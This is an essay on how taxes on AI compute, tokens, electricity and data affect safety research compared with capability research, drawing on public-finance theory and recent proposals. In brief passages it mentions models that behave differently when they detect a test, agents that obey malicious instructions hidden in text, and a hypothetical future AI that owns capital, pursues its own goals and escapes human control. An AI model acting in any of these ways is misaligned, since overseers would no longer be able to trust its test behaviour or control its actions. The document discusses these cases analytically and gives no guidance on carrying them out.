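# How taxes on AI compute, data and other inputs affect safety and capability work

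## What is being taxed, and what counts as safety work

Taxes on AI inputs, or *input levies*, are compulsory charges on the things companies use to build and run artificial intelligence: chips, computing time, electricity, data, and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Economists argued about "robot taxes" for years before language models arrived. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how the argument has since moved into federal bills, state budgets and essays by the heads of AI companies. Companies use the same chips and electricity to make AI systems more capable and to make them less likely to cause harm. A levy on these shared inputs can raise the cost of both kinds of work, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

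### Where a levy can attach

AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers sell these to companies that install them in data centres, which need electricity to run and water for cooling. The owner of a data centre either uses the chips itself or rents them out as cloud computing. A developer trains a base model by running a large body of data through the chips, then adjusts the model for particular uses in a stage called post-training. Each question a user sends to the finished model requires more computation, called inference. Developers commonly bill business customers by the token for inference through an API (an interface that lets one program call on another). Computing power used at any of these stages is called *compute*.

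*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten possible taxes on data centres, including taxes on electricity, water, emissions and cloud computing. It also lists two on chips (a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee), three on data, and ten on AI companies and their products, including a token tax. The other nine are taxes on employers who automate and general reforms such as a higher corporate income tax. These nine do not tax AI inputs, and neither do several of the company taxes, such as the one on windfall profits.

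What the tax misses depends on which step is taxed. Faivre and Cen consider three options. A tax on tokens or API calls reaches inference and the downstream firms that build on other people's models, but it misses most of the training that produced those models. A tax on purchases of data-centre compute reaches both training and inference, but it misses large firms that build their own data centres, because they don't purchase the compute. Lawmakers could extend the tax to internal use, but they would have to charge by the hour or some other physical unit, since there is no sale price. An excise (a tax on one specific good or activity) on data-centre electricity has the widest coverage, because even a firm's private facility draws power. But it also taxes a lot of computing unrelated to AI, unless the two can be metered separately.

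A token tax would not apply to experiments a developer runs on its own model, whether they concern safety or capability, because the developer sells no tokens. An outside group testing the same model through the API would face the tax on every query because it buys the tokens. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, proposes taxing only final consumption and exempting sales between businesses. This could reduce the burden on outside researchers, but the effect would depend largely on whether a university laboratory or a non-profit testing group counts as a final consumer.

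### Base, rate, taxpayer and incidence

The *tax base* is what the law taxes, such as the electricity a data centre draws. The *rate* is the charge per unit of the base. It can be a percentage of the price, as in Irwin and colleagues' example of a 10% tax on tokens that cost $1, which comes to ten cents. It can also be a fixed sum, such as a few cents per kilowatt-hour. The *legal taxpayer* is whoever the law makes liable, which for an electricity excise would probably be the data-centre operator. The *remitter*, the company that sends in the money, may be a different one. For example, a model provider could collect a token tax from its customers as a shop collects sales tax. *Incidence* means who bears the cost once prices and wages have adjusted. If the operator raises its rents in response to the excise, some of the burden moves to the AI developers who rent from it, and perhaps from them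 to their users.

Incidence matters here because the legal taxpayer may do no AI research. A tax on a data-centre operator can raise the price that a three-person safety team pays to rent a few of its servers. How much of the tax the operator passes on depends on how easily each side can find alternatives. Irwin and colleagues list cost pass-through among the questions that economists still have to model.

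The choice between a percentage tax and a fixed one also matters more for AI than for most goods. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of a token has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, which would soon make any fixed charge per token either trivial or confiscatory. If a million tokens cost $10, for example, a fixed tax of $1 is 10% of the price. After a year of such decline, the tokens cost five cents and the tax is twenty times their price.

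Tokens are also an awkward tax base because they are not a standard unit. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies with the language. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked how anyone would identify one token. A tax based on the dollar amount of the customer's bill avoids part of this problem.

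### Safety work and capability work

*Capability work* is research and training meant to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. *Safety work* is research and operations meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do), security (protecting a model from theft and misuse) and monitoring (watching it in use).

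*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model to relate safety work to capability work. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the level of capability it has developed or deployed so far, and a safety range, which is the level it could develop or deploy safely. Deployment is safe if and only if the safety range lies above the frontier. Safety work raises the range, and capability work raises the frontier. In this model, a tax that slows both kinds of work could help or hurt safety, depending on which it slows more.

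Real projects can fit both definitions, because each definition depends on what the work is for, and the same work can serve both purposes. In training with human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. If they prefer answers that refuse to help with a crime and answers that follow instructions properly, the same training run makes the model both safer and a better product. Interpretability research can also serve both purposes. A researcher who finds the internal pattern behind a model's false statements may be able to suppress it, and customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer errors.

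This is true even of testing for danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and calls for more reliable ways to elicit them. A technique that helps testers draw out a model's hidden skills may well help paying users do the same.

A tax on compute could discourage some capability work but encourage efficiency research, which is also capability work because it lets developers do more with the same chips. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer who halves the arithmetic a model needs to write a given piece of code, while the output stays at 1,000 tokens. The developer would owe half as much under a tax on arithmetic operations, but the same amount under a tax on tokens. A compute tax therefore rewards developers for finding ways to use less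 compute. Faivre and Cen similarly expect an electricity tax to encourage more efficient training and inference, which would relieve the local grid.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), concludes that gains in capability and gains in safety are only partly correlated. How well an agent plans or uses its tools reveals little about whether it will obey malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads, and training aimed specifically at safety reduced that kind of weakness by more than general improvement would predict. Some safety work is therefore distinct from capability work, and a tax could in principle treat it differently, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Even without a tax incentive, according to *Safetywashing* (2024), companies present capability advances as safety progress to improve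 their image, and researchers frame capability work as safety to please grant-makers.

A tax authority is badly placed to do better because it works from invoices. An invoice for ten thousand hours of GPU time looks the same whether the buyer was testing a model for deception or training its successor. Technical records help a little. According to Irwin and colleagues, the large cloud companies already collect data on whether a job is training or inference, but safety work and capability work both use both kinds of job. Faivre and Cen find it hard even to separate AI from other computing. They ask, for instance, whether the electricity behind a search engine counts as AI-related when the results later become training data. They also warn that firms can relabel systems or make minor design changes to stay just outside a definition. Separating safety from capability would mean dividing up the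 work of a single research team, and sometimes of a single experiment.

### The "safety tax" that no government collects

In the AI safety literature, "tax" can also mean the added burden of making a system safe. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) credit the term "safety tax" to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). They define it as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values rather than an equivalent one that is not. A reader's summary beneath Christiano's *AI alignment landscape*, a short post presenting his 2019 talk, explains the related term "alignment tax" as the extra technical cost of safety. The developer works more slowly, spends more or ends up with a less capable product, and no government collects any money. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, a self-driving mode that works on city streets as well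 as highways performs better than a highway-only mode, but the maker must spend more to keep it equally safe.

From here on, *safety cost* means this sacrifice of performance, time or money, and "tax" means something a government collects. The safety cost can be small or even negative. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy an autonomous car unless it was both safe and capable, so its maker may lose nothing by making it safe.

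A government levy can change the safety cost, which is another reason to use separate terms for the two. Suppose a model uses $100 of computing to do a job, and a second model uses $10 of computing to check its answers. A 20% compute tax, passed on in full, raises the cost of the job to $120 and the cost of checking to $12. The safety cost rises by $2 but is still a tenth of the cost of the job. If the developer had instead paid a person $10 to check the answers, the tax would not have changed the safety cost.

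### What the taxes are for

Tax scholars usually name three purposes: raising revenue, redistributing income and influencing what taxpayers do. Faivre and Cen apply all three to AI. Revenue could pay for public services, or for the staff and equipment that regulators need to oversee AI. Redistribution could move money from the firms that gain from AI to the workers, artists and neighbours of data centres who lose from it. A *corrective tax*, or Pigouvian tax (after the economist Arthur Pigou), serves the third purpose by charging firms for harm to others. Ideally it equals the damage done by one more unit of the activity, so that the firm counts that damage among its own costs.

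Lawmakers have not always said which of these they have in mind. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object that people went straight to "which tax?" before settling what the tax should achieve. When the proposals of 2025 and 2026 state an aim, it is mostly to raise revenue or help displaced workers, judging from surveys and press reports rather than a count.

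A fiscal worry motivates these proposals. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and Korinek and Lockwood argue in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that the main burden will have to move elsewhere as AI reduces the demand for human work. Representative Greg Casar's token tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) presents proposals from token taxes to an excise on data-centre energy as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Irwin and colleagues say their token tax addresses economic risks, which they think the AI safety community has neglected in favour of the dangers of capable systems.

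There are also corrective proposals, but most concern electricity bills, water and local communities. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk from advanced AI among the harms a tax could address, but they call its probability and expected damage inherently speculative, which means nobody can set the rate. For the risks of very large models, they suggest taxes on excess profits, which they acknowledge do not price any particular harm. Jensen and colleagues come closer to a tax aimed at safety, asking how someone who wanted safer AI should set the price of compute, but their work is a theoretical model rather than a bill.

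Any effect that most of these levies have on safety work is therefore a side effect. A legislator who charges per kilowatt-hour to pay for grid upgrades has no reason to ask what the electricity is for. A charge meant to correct for strain on the grid should also ignore how the electricity is used, because a safety test strains the local grid as much as a training run that draws the same power.

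## How an input levy differs from income and consumption taxes

A profit tax, a consumption tax and an input levy can raise the same amount from the same company but change the cost of a safety project in different directions. A *profit tax*, the form of income tax that companies pay, applies to revenue minus costs. A *consumption tax* applies to what people buy for their own use. A company owes an input levy even if it never earns money from what it makes with the inputs.

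### One company under four taxes

A hypothetical AI developer has revenue of $1,000 million a year, half from consumers who subscribe to its chatbot and half from businesses that buy tokens through its API. It spends $600 million on rented compute, $200 million on wages and $50 million on data, which leaves a profit of $150 million. A government could raise $30 million from it by taxing its profit at 20%, its compute spending at 5%, its turnover (all its sales, with no deduction for costs) at 3%, or its sales to consumers at 6%.

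Now suppose the company adds a safety project that costs 100, with 60 for compute and 40 for researchers' wages, and brings in no revenue. It might, for example, spend a year testing whether its models behave differently when they detect a test. Or suppose it adds a capability project that also costs 100, with 90 for compute and 10 for wages, and brings in 120, again half from consumers. The table shows each tax separately and assumes all prices stay fixed.

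| Tax | Tax before either project | Change with the safety project | Change with the capability project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on profit | 30 | −20 | +4 |
| 5% on compute | 30 | +3 | +4.5 |
| 3% on turnover | 30 | 0 | +3.6 |
| 6% on consumer sales | 30 | 0 | +3.6 |

The safety project cuts profit from 150 to 50, so the profit tax falls from 30 to 10. This reduction is not a subsidy, because the government would have collected that 20 only if the company had kept the 100 as profit. The owners give up 80 in after-tax profit and the government gives up 20 in revenue. The compute tax rises by 3, which is 5% of the 60 spent on compute, and the company owes it even though the project earns nothing. The two sales taxes don't change because the project adds no sales.

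The capability project adds 20 to profit, so the 20% profit tax rises by 4. The 5% compute tax rises by 4.5 because the project spends 90 on compute. The 3% turnover tax applies to all 120 of the project's revenue and rises by 3.6. The 6% consumer tax also rises by 3.6, because 60 of that revenue comes from consumers. If businesses paid the whole 120, the consumer tax would not rise, and if consumers paid it all, the consumer tax would rise by 7.2. The turnover tax would rise by 3.6 in either case.

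So of the four taxes, only the compute tax raises the safety project's cost. It raises the capability project's cost more, by 4.5% compared with 3%, but only because the example gives that project a larger share of compute. If the two projects swapped their shares of compute and wages, the safety project's cost would rise more.

### Expensing and the ranking of projects

Before tax, the capability project gains the company 20 and the safety project costs it 100. After the profit tax, the gain is 16 and the cost is 80. The tax multiplies both numbers by 0.8, so it cannot change which project is more profitable or turn a gain into a loss.

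Let R be a project's revenue, C its total cost, and K the part of that cost spent on compute. The project's profit before tax is R − C. A profit tax at rate t leaves (1 − t)(R − C), which reduces every project's profit by the same proportion. A compute tax at rate c leaves R − C − cK, which reduces profit more for projects that spend more on compute. A project that uses a lot of compute can therefore become less profitable than one that uses little, even if it was more profitable before tax.

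For example, the company might have only 100 left to spend and have to choose between the capability project above and a security project. The security project also costs 100, but only 20 of that is compute, and it brings in 119 from banks that want a model that is hard for thieves to steal or misuse. Before tax, the capability project makes a profit of 20 and the security project 19. The capability project is still more profitable after the profit tax, at 16 compared with 15.2. Under the compute tax, the security project is more profitable, at 18 compared with 15.5.

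An input levy can also stop a project that would otherwise be profitable. If the capability project brought in 103 instead of 120, the company would gain 3 before tax and keep 2.4 after the profit tax. Either the compute tax of 4.5 or the turnover tax of 3.09 would turn that gain into a loss.

The profit tax has this property only if the company can deduct the whole cost of a project in the year it spends the money (*expensing*). Companies generally deduct wages and cloud bills at once, although some tax codes have made them spread research costs over several years. A company that buys its own chips usually has to spread the deduction over the life of the chips. Suppose it pays 100 for chips and deducts 20 a year for five years, starting in the year of purchase. At an interest rate of 10%, those deductions are worth about 83 in today's money, so at a 20% tax rate the tax relief is worth 16.7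 instead of 20. The missing 3.3 works like a 3.3% levy on chips, so a profit tax without expensing is partly an input levy. Wages deducted at once bear no such levy.

Expensing works as though the government owned a share of every project. Suppose an investment of 100 returns 110 a year later and the tax rate is 20%. With expensing, the government in effect contributes 20 and receives 22. The company contributes 80 and keeps 88, so it earns 10%, as it would without the tax. If the company could deduct the 100 only in the second year, it would contribute the full 100, pay 2 in tax on its gain of 10, and earn 8%.

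In the working paper behind their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write that under actual corporate taxes, deductions for depreciation and for interest on debt together roughly exempt the *normal return*, the return just high enough to make an investment worthwhile. If the law lets a company write off equipment faster than it wears out and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, the effective tax rate on the investment can fall below zero. When that happens, a company that borrows to buy chips is already subsidized, and a small compute tax would have to cancel that subsidy before it became a net burden.

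A profit tax can still shrink the safety budget, even though it doesn't change how the projects rank. It takes 30 from the company, and a company short of cash may first cut the project that earns no revenue.

Many companies would pay both a compute tax and a profit tax, and they could probably deduct the compute tax from their taxable profit. The company in the example would owe 3 in compute tax on its safety project and save 0.6 in profit tax by deducting it, for a net payment of 2.4. But it also deducts the 60 it spends on compute, which reduces the after-tax cost of that compute to 48. Since 2.4 is 5% of 48, the levy still makes compute 5% more expensive relative to wages.

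### How value-added tax refunds business purchases

Most countries outside the United States tax consumption through a *value-added tax* (VAT), which some call a goods and services tax (GST). The OECD's *International VAT/GST Guidelines* describe it as a broad tax on final consumption by households that businesses collect but in principle do not bear. Each business charges VAT on what it sells, subtracts the VAT it paid on what it bought, and sends the difference to the tax authority. In almost every country with a VAT, the seller states the tax on the invoice, and a business buyer claims that amount back as a credit.

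Suppose a 10% VAT replaced the four taxes in the example. The company would pay 60 of VAT on its compute and 5 on its data, charge its customers 100, and send the government the remaining 35. That is 10% of the 350 in value it added to what it bought, which equals its wages plus its profit. Its business customers would claim back the 50 they had paid, but its consumers could not claim back theirs.

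If the company then ran the safety project, it would pay its cloud supplier 6 more in VAT and send the government 6 less. The project would cost 100, as it would with no tax. The company would recover VAT on the capability project's costs in the same way, so a working VAT does not favour either kind of research.

The credit does not depend on making a profit. According to the OECD, a business whose credits exceed the tax on its sales receives a refund. In principle, a start-up that is training its first model and has no sales can therefore get a cash refund of the VAT on its compute. The refund may take time to arrive, and the OECD's guidelines describe that kind of cash-flow cost as one of the system's burdens.

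The United States has no federal VAT. Its states charge sales taxes, which in theory apply only to the sale to the final customer. Sellers don't charge the tax to businesses that qualify for an exemption, so there is nothing to refund later. With no existing federal system of credits to use, a federal token tax would need its own rules about who is exempt.

### Cascading and the two natures of a token tax

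Under a turnover tax, businesses get no refund of the tax paid on their inputs. Suppose a model developer sells 100 worth of tokens to a company that makes a coding tool. That company adds 100 worth of its own work and sells the result to a software house, which adds another 100 and sells to the public. If each seller passes on a 3% turnover tax in full, the first sale costs the buyer 103, the second 209.09 and the third 318.36. The government collects 18.36 on 300 worth of work, an effective rate of 6.1%, because the tax on each sale after the first also falls on earlier tax and on work already taxed. Economists call this *cascading*. A single company that did all three jobs and sold the result for 300 before tax would owe 9.

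Cascading penalises work that companies buy from each other, which often includes independent safety testing. A developer that tests a model with its own staff makes no extra sale, so it owes no turnover tax on the testing. If it hires an outside firm, the price will include the tax on the firm's fee and any tax on the tokens and cloud time the firm bought for the job. The developer can save money by bringing the tests in-house, where they are harder for outsiders to check. A VAT would not create this incentive, because the developer could reclaim the tax on the testing firm's invoice.

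A token tax is a consumption tax when a person buys tokens for private use, and an input levy when a business buys them to produce something else. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is consuming the answer. A law firm that has a model read contracts is using the answer to make its own product, and its clients will pay part of the tax in their fees. If all of the invented company's revenue comes from tokens, the 6% tax on consumers is a consumption tax, while the 3% turnover tax is both a consumption tax and an input levy.

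This is why Korinek and Lockwood want token taxes only at the retail level. Irwin and colleagues, who also exempt sales between businesses, judge the risk to innovation to be low for a token tax and high for a tax on arithmetic operations. Their rating is not based on measurement, and it depends on the exemption, because a token tax on businesses would raise their costs much as a tax on arithmetic operations would.

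The exemption conflicts with another aim of Irwin and colleagues, who present the token tax as a kind of robot tax that should bring the tax on automated work close to the tax on human work. A company that replaces its call centre with AI agents buys its tokens as a business, so it would pay nothing. Faivre and Cen, who worry about the payroll tax that governments lose when this happens, discuss a tax on companies' own use of AI through APIs. They call it a consumption tax, but it cannot be one in the OECD's terms, because businesses by definition do not engage in final consumption. It would affect research in the same way as an input levy. Faivre and Cen also point out that it could push companies to build their own models instead of buying tokens, although they doubt that a low rate would persuade many companies for which AI is only a tool.

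If the law exempts businesses, someone also has to decide which purchases are business purchases. A self-employed programmer may use one subscription for both client work and private questions. VAT authorities already have to work out how much of a purchase was private when the owners of a business use it themselves.

### Who gets no relief

A deduction helps a company only when it has a profit to deduct it from. If the company in the example had revenue of 700 instead of 1,000, it would lose 150 a year and owe no profit tax, so deducting the cost of the safety project would save it nothing this year. Many tax systems would let it carry the loss forward and deduct it from later profits. If it had to wait five years, the relief of 20 would be worth about 12.4 in today's money at 10% interest. The company would owe the full compute tax even in a year when it made a loss. It would have to pay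 the 30, plus another 3 for the safety project, from borrowed money or its investors' capital.

A charity that tests AI models usually pays no profit tax, so it gains nothing from the deduction. The charity may also have to bear value-added tax (VAT), which costs the company nothing. An organisation generally needs taxable sales to reclaim VAT on its purchases, and a group that lives on grants and publishes its results for free may have none. The OECD acknowledges that many VAT systems place a burden on organisations engaged in non-business activities. It also lists goods or services supplied without payment among the cases where a country may legitimately refuse to refund the tax.

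The finance division of the University of Sussex, in Britain, tells researchers that research funded by grants from charities, government or funding councils is outside the scope of VAT, and that the university cannot recover VAT on costs directly related to it. The University of Exeter's *Research*, a page of VAT guidance, gives the same rule for publicly and charitably funded work. Sussex can recover all the VAT on costs directly related to research it carries out as a business, and a proportion of the VAT on overheads that serve both kinds of activity, such as the costs of an administrative department.

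At the standard UK VAT rate of 20%, a university safety group with a charitable grant of £100,000 for cloud computing can buy only about £83,000 worth, because it cannot reclaim the VAT. The university pays no VAT on its researchers' wages, so for this group the tax works as a 20% levy on compute and other purchases. If an AI company commissioned the same experiment from the same researchers as business research, the university could reclaim the tax. The burden therefore falls most heavily on researchers whose funding does not depend on the companies they study. Grant-funded groups doing capability work bear it equally, but companies that do capability work commercially can normally reclaim their VAT.

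A new compute tax would add to this difference. Suppose the safety project spends 60 on compute before the tax, and the cloud supplier passes on a 5% levy in full. A profitable company pays 2.4 more after deducting the levy from its taxable profit, and a company making a loss pays 3 more. A charity that cannot reclaim VAT pays 3.6 more, because the 20% VAT also applies to the levy.

VAT treats a grant-funded laboratory much as it treats a household. A token tax that exempted sales between businesses but copied VAT's definitions would charge the laboratory the full rate. Korinek and Lockwood say that AI systems used in research should be outside a token tax. To cover research by charities and universities, the law would have to name those institutions or exempt research regardless of who does it.

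### Taxes on researchers' pay

Payroll taxes and income taxes on wages also raise the cost of research, by making researchers more expensive to employ. As Faivre and Cen note, payroll taxes apply only to human labour, and employers and employees both contribute. A payroll tax of 15% on the invented company's wage bill of 200 would raise 30, the same as the other taxes. The safety project, with wages of 40, would add 6 to the tax bill, and the capability project, with wages of 10, would add 1.5. The compute tax had the opposite effect, adding more to the cost of the capability project.

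How heavily a payroll tax falls on real research depends on researchers' pay and on who bears the tax. Some countries charge payroll contributions only up to a certain wage, as the United States does with its Social Security tax, so the tax may be a small part of the cost of a highly paid researcher. Employers may also recover some of the tax by paying lower wages, though that is harder when laboratories are competing for the same people.

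Moving a task from people to a model can change which tax applies. If a safety team hires ten people to read transcripts of a model's conversations and look for deception, the employer pays payroll tax on their wages. If the team has another model read the transcripts, there are no wages to tax, but the work is subject to any compute tax in force.

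## What economists mean by a neutral tax

A *neutral tax* does not change the choice between two activities. The profit tax in the earlier example was neutral between the company's projects because it took the same share of every gain and loss. A tax can be neutral about one choice but not another. A charge on GPU time treats two research teams alike if they spend the same share of their budgets on compute, but it encourages both to replace compute with staff. Economists therefore have several criteria of neutrality, each about a different choice. The proofs behind the main ones hold only under conditions that the AI industry may not meet.

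### Production efficiency

An economy has *production efficiency* if it could not make more of one good without making less of another. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), Diamond and Mirrlees found that a government should in general not sacrifice production efficiency to raise revenue or redistribute income, provided it sets its other taxes well. Taxes can change what people buy and how much they work, but they should not change how firms produce. The best tax system therefore does not tax *intermediate goods*, which one firm sells to another for use in production.

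Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of molecules with $100 of computing or pay technicians $110 to do it in a laboratory. A 20% compute tax raises the cost of computing to $120, so the company uses the technicians. The job now takes $110 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing from the compute tax. A tax on the finished medicine would have raised money without changing how the company screens molecules.

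The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best possible taxes left the economy producing less than it could. The government could then slightly lower the price of something that households buy and never sell, such as electricity. Households would buy a little more, and the economy could supply the extra from its unused capacity. Some people would be better off and nobody worse off, so the original taxes were not the best possible.

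The result holds only if firms are competitive and earn no pure profit, or if the government takes any such profit. A chip maker with few rivals does not fit that description. The government must also be able to tax everything consumers buy, at any rate, and a free chatbot has no price to tax. Diamond and Mirrlees discuss a similar problem with subsistence farms, whose dealings with consumers are hard to tax although their dealings with firms are not. They count such farms as consumers, which allows taxes on what the farms buy from firms. By the same reasoning, a government that cannot tax free chatbots could tax the computing behind them without breaking the rule.

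Safety work and capability work at an AI company both use compute as an input to production, so the rule exempts the compute for both from tax and their relative cost stays the same. But the theorem also assumes that producers do not directly harm consumers, so it gives no reason to exempt a training run that endangers other people.

### Equal rates on what people buy

Production efficiency concerns firms. Whether households should pay higher tax rates on some goods than on others is a separate question. The standard answer is a theorem from Atkinson and Stiglitz's *The Design of Tax Structure* (1976). *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the theorem's main condition as *weak separability*, which means that how people rank different baskets of goods does not depend on how much leisure they have.

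If people have the same tastes, and those tastes don't depend on how long they work, two people with the same money to spend will buy the same things, even if one worked twenty hours for it and the other forty. The government therefore can't tell from their purchases who finds it easier to earn. A steeper tax on high earnings could achieve the same redistribution as a special tax on yachts, at a lower cost. By this criterion, an AI subscription should be taxed at the same rate as a cinema ticket.

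The theorem has exceptions. Cremer, Pestieau and Rochet (2001) proved in *Direct versus indirect taxation* that taxing goods at different rates remains useful when people differ in both what they own and how productive they are, and the government can observe neither. The criterion is relevant to AI research mainly because grant-funded laboratories pay consumption taxes, as households do.

### The case against taxing capital

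A tax on income from savings falls on transactions between households and firms, so production efficiency does not rule it out. The argument against it is that it taxes spending more heavily the longer people save first. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 30% of that, leaving 3.5%. This works like a 1.4% tax on what someone buys after saving for one year and a 78% tax on what they buy after saving for forty, because the lost interest compounds.

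Chamley (1986) concluded in *Optimal Taxation of Capital Income in General Equilibrium with Infinite Lives* that the best long-run tax rate on capital income is zero. Kenneth Judd had reached much the same conclusion in 1985 from a different model, in which workers save nothing and capitalists live off their wealth. In *Taxing Capital Income*, Kehoe, Chari and Atkeson later relaxed Chamley's assumptions one by one and found that the result still held.

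Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that even in the original models the long-run tax on capital need not be zero. Much depends on how readily people shift spending between years when the return on saving changes. If they respond only weakly (an elasticity below one), news of a future tax makes them save more now, because they will need more wealth to support the same spending later. A government that wants to help workers can therefore encourage saving by raising the tax over time. In Judd's model the rate then climbs to a positive limit, and if the government has no spending to finance, the tax on wealth approaches 100%. With a higher elasticity the rate does fall to zero, but possibly only after centuries.

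Straub and Werning also reject the compounding argument as a firm reason never to tax capital. In *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, Sanchirico (2020) is sceptical of both sides and traces their results to an oddity in how the mathematics treats infinity that matters little for actual tax policy.

Even if a general tax on capital income were a good idea, a compute tax would distort production because it singles out chips from other capital. A company choosing between more chips and more laboratory equipment would pay the tax only on the chips. Gordon and Patel would strengthen the taxation of capital income, where much of the gain from AI is likely to end up, instead of adding a special tax on AI.

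### People and machines

Another criterion is how taxes on workers compare with taxes on the machines that could replace them. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25% in the 2010s, but software and equipment at about 5% after the tax law of 2017. They argued that this gap leads firms to automate tasks that people could do at a lower cost to society. In their analysis, the best rates depend on how strongly the supply of labour and of capital responds to tax, so the two rates need not be equal. They preferred to correct those rates, with a tax on automation as a fallback.

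*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), a post by the economist Brian Albrecht in the newsletter Economic Forces, includes a similar point from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. He says that, counting payroll taxes, a company with 1,000 workers pays more total tax than a company with the same revenue and 1,000 machines.

This criterion can support a tax that production efficiency forbids. For the safety team that can have either people or a model read its transcripts, a 15% payroll tax favours the model, and a 15% compute tax would roughly cancel that advantage. Diamond and Mirrlees's production efficiency rule doesn't require this correction, because it allows taxes on what households sell to firms, including labour. It rules out the compute tax because cloud companies sell compute to other firms.

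Governments have a looser version of the principle. At a ministerial conference in Ottawa in 1998, the OECD presented a framework for taxing electronic commerce that calls for neutrality between electronic and conventional trade. Taxpayers who carry out similar transactions should face similar taxes, so that they make business decisions for economic reasons rather than tax reasons. A tax on the tokens used in machine translation, with no matching tax on human translation, would seem to fail this test, though it might pass if the translator's payroll tax counts as a matching tax.

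### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood apply these ideas to an economy in which AI gradually takes over human work. In their first stage, machines do a growing share of production but people still consume the results, so they advise governments to tax that consumption and not the machines. Taxes on compute and robots fall on capital that firms can produce more of, so they would discourage investment. In their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company, which according to the article had no input into the analysis.

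A retail token tax that exempts business use passes the test of production efficiency, but it needs more justification if its rate is higher than the general rate on consumer goods. Korinek and Lockwood offer a partial defence. They argue that governments now keep consumption taxes fairly uniform because taxes weaken the incentive to work, which limits how much governments can tax. If work matters less, consumption taxes could rise, and there would be more benefit in setting different rates for goods that are easy to tax and goods on which people evade tax.

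Another of their reasons for unequal rates supports the opposite conclusion. A uniform tax makes a dishwasher more expensive compared with washing up by hand, because nobody pays tax on their own time. To offset this, they suggest higher rates on goods that people use in time-consuming activities. An AI assistant that fills in forms or plans a holiday saves time, as a dishwasher does, so by that reasoning it should have a lower tax rate than most goods.

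Economists also distinguish the normal return on an investment from *rent*, which is any return above that. A tax on rent does not discourage the investment. If chip makers earn monopoly profits, a government could tax those profits without taxing the chips. But rent is hard to tell from a reward for risk, since a company that made a fortune on one chip may have lost money on several others.

Their advice changes in the second stage, when autonomous AI systems own much of the economy's capital and use a growing share of its output for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of what the economy produces. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital, spends some of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. The government takes a share of what the system would otherwise reinvest and gives it to people. A higher rate gives people more now but leaves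 less capital to tax later.

In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people place on next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. The rate does not depend on how productive the AI is. If people are less willing to move consumption between years and the capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the rate rises to about 11%.

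Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxation would mean much in that world. He asks why an AI that humans no longer controlled would let them tax it. If humans did control it, he thinks taxing capital would be less of a change from current policy than the theory implies, because most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits. He suggests that they do so partly to make the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that the standard models leave out.

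Korinek and Lockwood's model cannot be used to rank safety work against capability work. They treat taxes as a way to raise revenue, and state that they do not analyse taxes that correct for the social harms or existential risks of AI. In their summary of how to implement a compute tax, they recommend exempting AI development altogether, and this exemption would cover both kinds of work.

### A compute tax as a brake

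Albrecht goes further, and judges a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance. Compute is used in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so the tax raises costs in all of them. It also discourages investment in data centres, and he thinks the case against taxing capital applies even in the short run, a stronger claim than Chamley made. He adds that computing can move abroad, and that the tax's base is so small that raising much money would require very high rates. The damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate.

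He even raises the possibility of a subsidy. A firm that makes or uses more chips may help others learn to make them more cheaply, and new uses of AI may benefit people who never paid for them. His heading puts the best rate below zero, but he claims only that the case for a positive tax is not obvious. He suspects that Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, may keep most of the benefit of learning for itself, and he distrusts arguments from side effects in general, whether they make AI look very good or very dangerous.

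Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* that Albrecht quotes. Albrecht agrees that the tax would slow automation, but he counts the lost output as its cost. Gordon and Patel point out that a government cannot fully have both the slowdown and the revenue, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base.

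A tax that slows automation does not necessarily reduce the danger from AI. If a tax led a bank to keep its call centre staff, it would reduce automation without making any model safer. If it also reduced the computing that developers spend on testing, new models could be less well tested.

### When the theory allows a robot tax

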